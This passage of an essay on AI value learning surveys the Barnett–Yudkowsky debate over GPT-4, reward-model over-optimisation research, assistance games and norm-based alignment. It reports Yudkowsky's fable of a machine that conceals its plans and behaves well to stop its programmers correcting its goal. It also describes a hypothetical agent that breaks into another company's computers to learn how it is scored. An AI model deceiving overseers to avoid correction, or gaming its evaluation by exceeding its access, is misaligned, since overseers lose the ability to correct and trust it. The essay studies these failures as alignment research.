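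These experiments mostly test judgments about what someone wants or intends, rather than which of their actions were mistakes. A more direct test would be to show people and models the same new episodes, some involving temptation or false beliefs, and ask both which actions the person in each episode would be right to regret. Running the test in the United States and India would show whether the models' answers vary with the culture as people's do. If models agreed with people about as often as people in the same country agreed with one another, the case for Armstrong's fifth premise would be much stronger.

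### The dispute about GPT-4

Long before these experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a device that produces whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user wishes for her to be further from its centre. The user doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, so the device can grant the wish in ways that kill her. The device also has a button for users who regret a wish, and it avoids any future in which someone presses that button. A burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button, and this outcome meets the device's criterion because the button is never pressed.

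Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about one part of this problem, specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would. He didn't claim that they had expected machines to be unable to understand human values. Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because a machine that understands values might lie about them or say nothing. But anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer, and Barnett expected its successors to do this well enough to serve as the function.

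Barnett also noted that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, even when that differs from what they literally say. By contrast, Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". Barnett's evidence was mostly everyday experience with GPT-4, and his post gives no measured rate of agreement with people. He granted that the function wouldn't make a machine care about maximising it.

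Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He considers prediction the easy problem and says the essay about wishes concerns the hard one, getting a machine to prefer something. He argues that because human values are complex, designers have to get something large and intricate into the machine's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. He admitted that he and his colleagues hadn't expected GPT-4, and said this was why their older writings didn't guard against the misreading.

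Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, asked what the function was for, since a machine could already get human judgements by asking people. Another participant remarked that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks what is good would also be very short. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the machine's plans, whereas a language model built into the machine could use all the information the machine has. This is a fair answer to Bensinger's question, because if training a machine takes a million judgements about new situations, nobody could collect them by telephone.

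Bensinger also argued that a machine with bad goals can still give good answers. He quoted a fable from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, in which programmers build a machine to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy. Later it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. When the machine becomes clever enough to predict that they will correct it again, it hides its next plan and behaves well, and the programmers are delighted by how many moral problems it gets right. The machine understands what people want and uses that understanding to keep them from changing its goal.

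Soares replied that the hard part was picking out goals that remain good when a very powerful machine pursues them, not answering ethical questions as well as a person. He thought that sufficiently careful people could pick out such goals indirectly, for example by having the machine work out what people would want after reflection. When Barnett asked for something that people can do and the next models could not, Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the indirect approach, though he considered this only a loose test of the ability in question.

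Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". According to one commenter, Barnett means what people say when asked about their values, while MIRI means what people would conclude after long and idealised reflection. GPT-4 can report the first fairly well, but it can't simply report the second, because that reflection hasn't happened and there is no record of its conclusions.

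Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate another commenter's summary of his position, which was that the complexity of human values matters less once a short piece of code can ask GPT what is good. But as a model learns more about the world, bad goals also become easier to describe. According to a reply in the discussion, the important thing is how simple the desired goal is compared with the undesired ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed rewards suggests an extreme case. An instruction to do what the model classifies as bad is as short as one to do what it classifies as good, so neither is simpler, but designers who have such a model can choose between them by changing one word.

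For everyday judgements, Barnett seems to be right that language models have made the fifth premise easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Bensinger mostly object to the further step from having the function to building a machine that acts on it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) continued the wider dispute in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They complained that critics of Yudkowsky and Soares had no single standard argument to answer.

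### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Distinguishing three achievements makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose a language model runs the household of the woman who eats cake every evening.

| Achievement | In the woman's case | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human judgements | The model predicts that most people would call the cake a mistake | It agrees with people about new cases |
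| Representing what someone wants | It has an estimate of her wants that guides its answers to many different questions | Changing the estimate inside the model changes all of those answers |
| Acting on what someone wants | It helps her skip the cake | It still does so when another action would earn it a higher score |

A model could predict judgements without a single estimate of her wants, for example by using one pattern for questions about cake and an unrelated one for questions about exercise. Its answers might then contradict each other in situations unlike those in its training text. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) investigates a similar question about beliefs by inferring a hidden belief from a model's behaviour and checking how well it predicts the model's outputs. The paper concludes that highly capable models are usefully described as having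 beliefs, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. This makes it more plausible that such models also have stable estimates of what people want, but the experiment doesn't test that.

In the older methods, designers fed the inferred reward function straight into a program that searched for the best policy, so the machine automatically acted on the wants it had inferred. A language model has no built-in connection between inferring wants and acting on them. Developers train it first to predict text and then to behave in ways that score well, and neither step guarantees that what it has learned about people's wants will control what it does. None of Armstrong's six premises covers this, so designers who rely on language models must also assume that the machine acts on what it infers.

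This premise could fail if a model correctly predicts a human judgement and still acts against it. Suppose developers test an agent's hacking skills, and the agent breaks into another company's computers to find out how the developers are scoring it. If someone had asked beforehand, the agent might have answered correctly that the company didn't want anyone to break in. Yudkowsky and Bensinger have this kind of failure in mind when they argue that knowing what people want is not enough.

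Such a break-in would show little about value learning if nobody had built the agent to infer what the company wanted and then pursue it.

The agent's behaviour would also have more than one explanation. It may have known that the rules forbade the break-in and gone ahead anyway to get a better score, or it may have meant to follow the rules but wrongly concluded that they allowed the break-in. These explanations are two planner-reward pairs for the same policy, and the impossibility theorem applies to machines as much as to people.

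The same ambiguity affected the argument about GPT-4. One commenter asked how anybody could know that the model predicts human preferences without sharing them. Another thought that current models do care about what people want, and that the real problem is making powerful machines care reliably. Transcripts of a model's reasoning and access to its internal workings can help answer such questions, but researchers still need assumptions to interpret this evidence.

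Barnett would turn a language model's knowledge into action by training an agent on the model's judgments about which outcomes are good. In the discussion of his post, he gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working, assuming researchers also find a way to make the agent adopt the goal they train it on. Yudkowsky considers that the hard part. An agent trained heavily on the judgments might also learn to exploit their errors.

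Researchers could measure the gap between what a model knows and how it acts. They could first ask it which of 100 actions a user would object to, then give it tasks in which those actions would raise its score. If the user objects to all 100, and the model recognises 95 of them but still takes 20 of those, it has 5 failures of knowledge and 20 failures to act on what it knows. Better value learning could correct the 5 but not the 20. The model would have to be unaware that it was being tested, because the machine in the fable would also have passed a test it recognised.

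## How much must be learned, and whether it holds in new situations

A machine that reliably acts on what it infers can still do harm if its inferences fail in new situations. Armstrong's sixth premise is that the assumptions behind those inferences stay good enough wherever the machine acts. How much this demands depends on the task. A machine that sets an alarm needs to know little about its owner and rarely faces new situations. A machine that redesigned its owner's town would need to know far more, and would create situations nobody has seen before.

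### Four tasks

The table compares four things a machine might do for the man who keeps pressing the snooze button.

| Task | What the machine must know | What a misreading costs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether he will snooze | what he usually does | a wrong prediction, which the morning exposes |
| Manage his alarm | whether he wants the sleep or the breakfast | some sleep or some breakfasts |
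| Run his household while he can overrule it | roughly what he wants at home, and which of his reactions are objections | whatever goes wrong before he notices |
| Reshape the world for him unsupervised | what he wants in every situation it could bring about | possibly everything he values, permanently |

The impossibility theorem doesn't prevent a machine from predicting what he will do. It applies to managing his alarm only if the machine is meant to do better than he does, because the designers must then assume whether or not snoozing is a mistake. They can state that assumption and ask him whether he likes the result.

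If he can overrule the machine, the theorem applies to his objections too. Suppose the machine removes the snooze button and he puts it back. He may be rejecting the change or giving in to the same weakness again, and the machine can't tell which from his behaviour alone. But a single assumption, for example that his evening instructions are the ones that count, would settle many such cases. An unsupervised machine gets no further instructions, so its assumptions must already be right about everything it might change.

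### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), Paul Christiano named the two ends of a range in how much a machine learns about what a person wants. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing their goals after their death and, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals the person is already pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones.

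Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow kind as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting this to carry over to novel circumstances. Because the definition depends only on results, plain imitation counts, although one commenter doubted that it would on Christiano's definition. Shah thinks both definitions point at the same thing. His has no sharp boundary, since a domain can be as small as someone's taste in food or as large as their life goals. He also notes that nearly all research on preference learning, and most research on IRL, aims at the narrow kind, so its successes are evidence mainly about the easier tasks in the table.

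The impossibility results matter most for ambitious value learning, which has to separate a person's wants from their mistakes across a whole life. Shah adds that in situations nobody has faced, people haven't yet developed criteria for judging the outcome, a difficulty the theorem doesn't cover.

Christiano expects the narrow approach to go further than it may appear to, though he grants that a clever machine will eventually make plans that no person would think of. People have fairly clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their machines, gaining resources and finding out what they want. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and leave the deeper questions to its owners. It could also remove errors from their deliberations, or help them form more sophisticated plans, without having its own view of what they should conclude.

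This replaces a vast number of questions with a few, but the answers to those few have to be robust. Christiano acknowledges that the machine would need a sound concept of "meaningful control". It would also have to make trade-offs between instrumental goals. How much of the man's free time is worth giving up for more money depends on what he would do with each, so a machine that has learned only his subgoals may be unable to tell which to favour when circumstances change. Christiano answers that the machine can keep collecting data and asking its users as its situation changes. That suits the household task, but a machine that acts unsupervised can't do it.

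### Where Armstrong expects shared judgements to fail

Armstrong is confident in shared judgements only in typical situations, and he measures how typical a situation is by the minds in it, not by the technology. He considers the universe of *Star Trek* more typical than seventh-century China because its aliens are slight variations on modern people. The Chinese of that time would have had very different ideas about society, hierarchy and good behaviour, though even they are typical compared with the full range of possible minds.

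People's ability to read one another works only in typical situations and varies somewhat between people and cultures, so he expects methods built on it to generalise poorly to new situations and sometimes to new people. A machine might fail to judge a new case as people would, or it might copy a human judgement that is unreliable in that case.

Unlimited data might not prevent the inherited kind of failure. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter objected to Shah's idea of observing people in simulated worlds with false memories, because someone with different experiences becomes a different person with different values. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and adding only experiences from the present onwards. He conceded that if values depend this heavily on experience, any attempt to find a person's true utility function is doomed.

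### What happens when a machine optimises a learned score

Reward models allow a partial test of Armstrong's prediction, because developers use them to search for the highest-scoring answers, which may be very different from any the evaluators saw.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this search affects quality. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human evaluators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results against the true scores.

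One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where d measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.) The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the proxy's own score equals d.

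| Answers to choose from | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Searching beyond about 1,400 answers makes the result worse even though the proxy score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so it does more than describe the data it was fitted to.

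Ordinary noise explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that the proxy scores 3 points above average then has an expected true score only 1.5 points above average, because half of its apparent advantage is luck. But a higher proxy score would still mean a better answer on average, so such noise can't make the true score fall. A likely reason for the fall is that searching hard for high proxy scores turns up strange answers on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

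More comparisons and larger proxies both improved the results. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so greater ability did not by itself cause faster over-optimisation. However, the experiment used GPT-3 models, and another model assigned the true scores, so any mistakes that model made about what people want would not have shown up in the results.

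### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model on comparisons left out of its training data, by counting how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this measure and counts a tie as half right. But the left-out comparisons can still resemble the training data, for example when they come from the same users asking the same sorts of questions.

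*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment that tested a reward model on changed inputs. The model was right 72.3 per cent of the time on familiar prompts and answers. Its accuracy fell to 70.3 per cent when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7 per cent when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. The random words removed almost a third of its advantage over chance. The survey calls the generalisation of existing reward models very limited, but this experiment tested changes in wording, not situations that raise new questions about what people want.

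Reward models also score lower on new questions from people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used fresh prompts instead of reusing those from older tests, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop must come from difficulty, because the new test is meant to be harder. The drop still matters in practice, because scores on the new test closely track how useful reward models are for selecting answers and training chatbots.

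Another way to find failures is to look for disagreement between reward models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large pool of open-ended prompts and uses a separate judge to decide which model is right. It reports systematic failures to generalise. Because the test selects for conflict, it can't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use, but rare failures can matter a great deal under optimisation, which may find them.

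### How much data strong optimisation needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. Their answer is roughly

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow between the optimised answers and the usual ones.

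The logarithm comes from how slowly the best of many random draws improves. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M. Under the formula, doubling the limit imposed by the data requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as log M. If developers allow less divergence, they waste data, and if they allow more, they risk over-optimisation.

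Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best true score rose as predicted, and the formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation with the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the labels. The test prompts were new but came from the same collection as the training prompts, so each further improvement takes far more data than the last even when the prompts resemble those used in training.

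Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply similar reasoning to machines that are extremely good at achieving their goals. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. To define a catastrophe, they compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, so it falls over and does no harm. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold set between these two outcomes.

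They argue that under natural conditions almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable machine to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A comparison between two given answers supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply at most 300,000. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

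How worrying this is depends on whether the conditions hold. Marklund and colleagues assume that the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth almost nothing compared with life today. That seems plausible for a machine that can bring about nearly anything, but implausible for one that manages an alarm. Their argument is also about fixed objectives, so it applies much more directly to the unsupervised task than to the household one, where the owner can change the objective after the first bad result.

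Designers can also limit how hard a machine searches. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* gives the example of a quantiliser, which picks at random from a small top-scoring fraction of a set of actions. Choosing randomly among the top 100 of 1,000 answers gives up some of the gain from searching, but makes the machine less likely to pick the one answer that the reward model scored far too high.

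### Staying uncertain and asking

In an assistance game, a person and a machine pursue the same reward function, but the machine is uncertain what that function is and learns about it from the person. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask what the person wants.

Suppose the assistant thinks removing the snooze button is equally likely to make each of the man's mornings better by 0.2 or worse by 0.1. Removing it is then worth 0.05 on average, and leaving it is worth 0. If the assistant asks first and he answers correctly, it removes the button only when he would benefit, which is worth 0.1 on average. Asking is therefore better if the question bothers him by less than 0.05.

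However, the machine needs a model of him to interpret his answer. Suppose it asks at half past six, when he would tell it to leave the button alone whichever he really wants. If its model includes this, it learns nothing from his answer and asks again in the evening. But a machine that assumes his answers are right nine times out of ten at any hour becomes 90 per cent sure that he wants the sleep. If it treats a second morning's answer as independent evidence, it becomes almost 99 per cent sure. Another question is then worth less than 0.003 to it, so it stops asking.

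Shah argues more generally in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that starting out uncertain about the reward function doesn't help if the machine's learning rule contains a false model of people. Once the machine has learned everything it can, it maximises the average of the reward functions that remain possible, and that average is itself a single reward function. He notes that most researchers don't regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem, though it is useful for other reasons.

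A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed that the machine first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then learn their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter said he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. Shah thought the inferred values might still be close enough for a very good future.

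So asking makes the household task considerably safer, as long as the machine stays unsure where its model of the person is weak. The sixth premise is still needed, because a model of how people answer questions can also fail in an unfamiliar situation.

### Agreed standards in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers shouldn't expect a reward model to generalise widely. Evaluators comparing two answers usually judge something specific, such as which one follows the instructions better, rather than which would be better for the user's life as a whole. A score based on such judgements can be adequate for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. But it is unlikely to guide a machine well outside the context of those judgements.

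For machines with a wider scope, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards that fit the machine's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant ideally would, which means not carrying a person's preferences from one context to another without good reason, leaving hard choices to the person, and refusing to harm others on the person's behalf. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards. For instance, the standards could let copyright holders veto a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it.

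This leaves a machine with less to learn, because it needs to comply with a limited set of requirements rather than work out how everyone ranks every outcome. People who disagree about what is best may still agree on what a household assistant must never do. A standard can also specify what the machine should do when it is unsure, such as leave things as they are.

But a machine has to interpret a standard to apply it. Suppose that household assistants must not take away their owner's options without permission. If an assistant moves the alarm clock into the next room, its owner can still snooze, but he has to get out of bed to do it. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what the rule is for and what he would mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that agreements are incomplete, and suggest relying on what the parties would have agreed to. But this is another fact about people that a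 machine can't infer from their behaviour without assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list reasoning about whether a norm applies in a new situation as an ability that researchers still have to develop.

The proposal is most convincing as a reason not to attempt the unsupervised task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the goal of building one powerful system to optimise humanity's combined preferences, and prefer many systems with limited roles. The sixth premise then has to hold only within each role, and a misreading in one role should do less damage.

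### Evidence for or against the sixth premise

Accuracy on unfamiliar cases means little unless we know how well people agree about them. Researchers could train a reward model on judgements about familiar matters, then test it on situations outside its training data, with several people judging each one. If the model's agreement with people fell from 80 to 75 per cent while people's agreement with one another fell from 85 to 80, the premise would look sound for those situations. If the model's agreement with people fell to 60 per cent while people still agreed with one another, Armstrong's prediction about generalisation would be right. If people stopped agreeing with one another, the model would have no shared judgement to learn.

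A second experiment would repeat the over-optimisation studies with human judges and unfamiliar prompts. If the judges kept preferring the machine's choices as it searched among 100, 10,000 and a million answers, that would support the premise. If their approval peaked at a much smaller number of answers than on familiar prompts, the assumptions would be good enough for light use in new situations but unsafe for strong optimisation.

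A machine that fails in new situations is less dangerous if it can detect that they are new. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that reward models' scores vary considerably more on inputs from unfamiliar domains, so a wide spread in scores might signal that the machine should stop and ask. Researchers would need to check that this signal also appears for the answers found by an intensive search for high scores, because a reward model that scores those answers wrongly but consistently would give no warning.

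None of these experiments tests whether people's judgements stay the same over time. To test that, researchers could ask people what they want from a technology before it arrives, then ask them again after they have lived with it for several years. If most stood by their earlier answers, a machine could reasonably rely on present judgements for the near future, but if most reversed them, even a machine that had copied those judgements perfectly would have been wrong.
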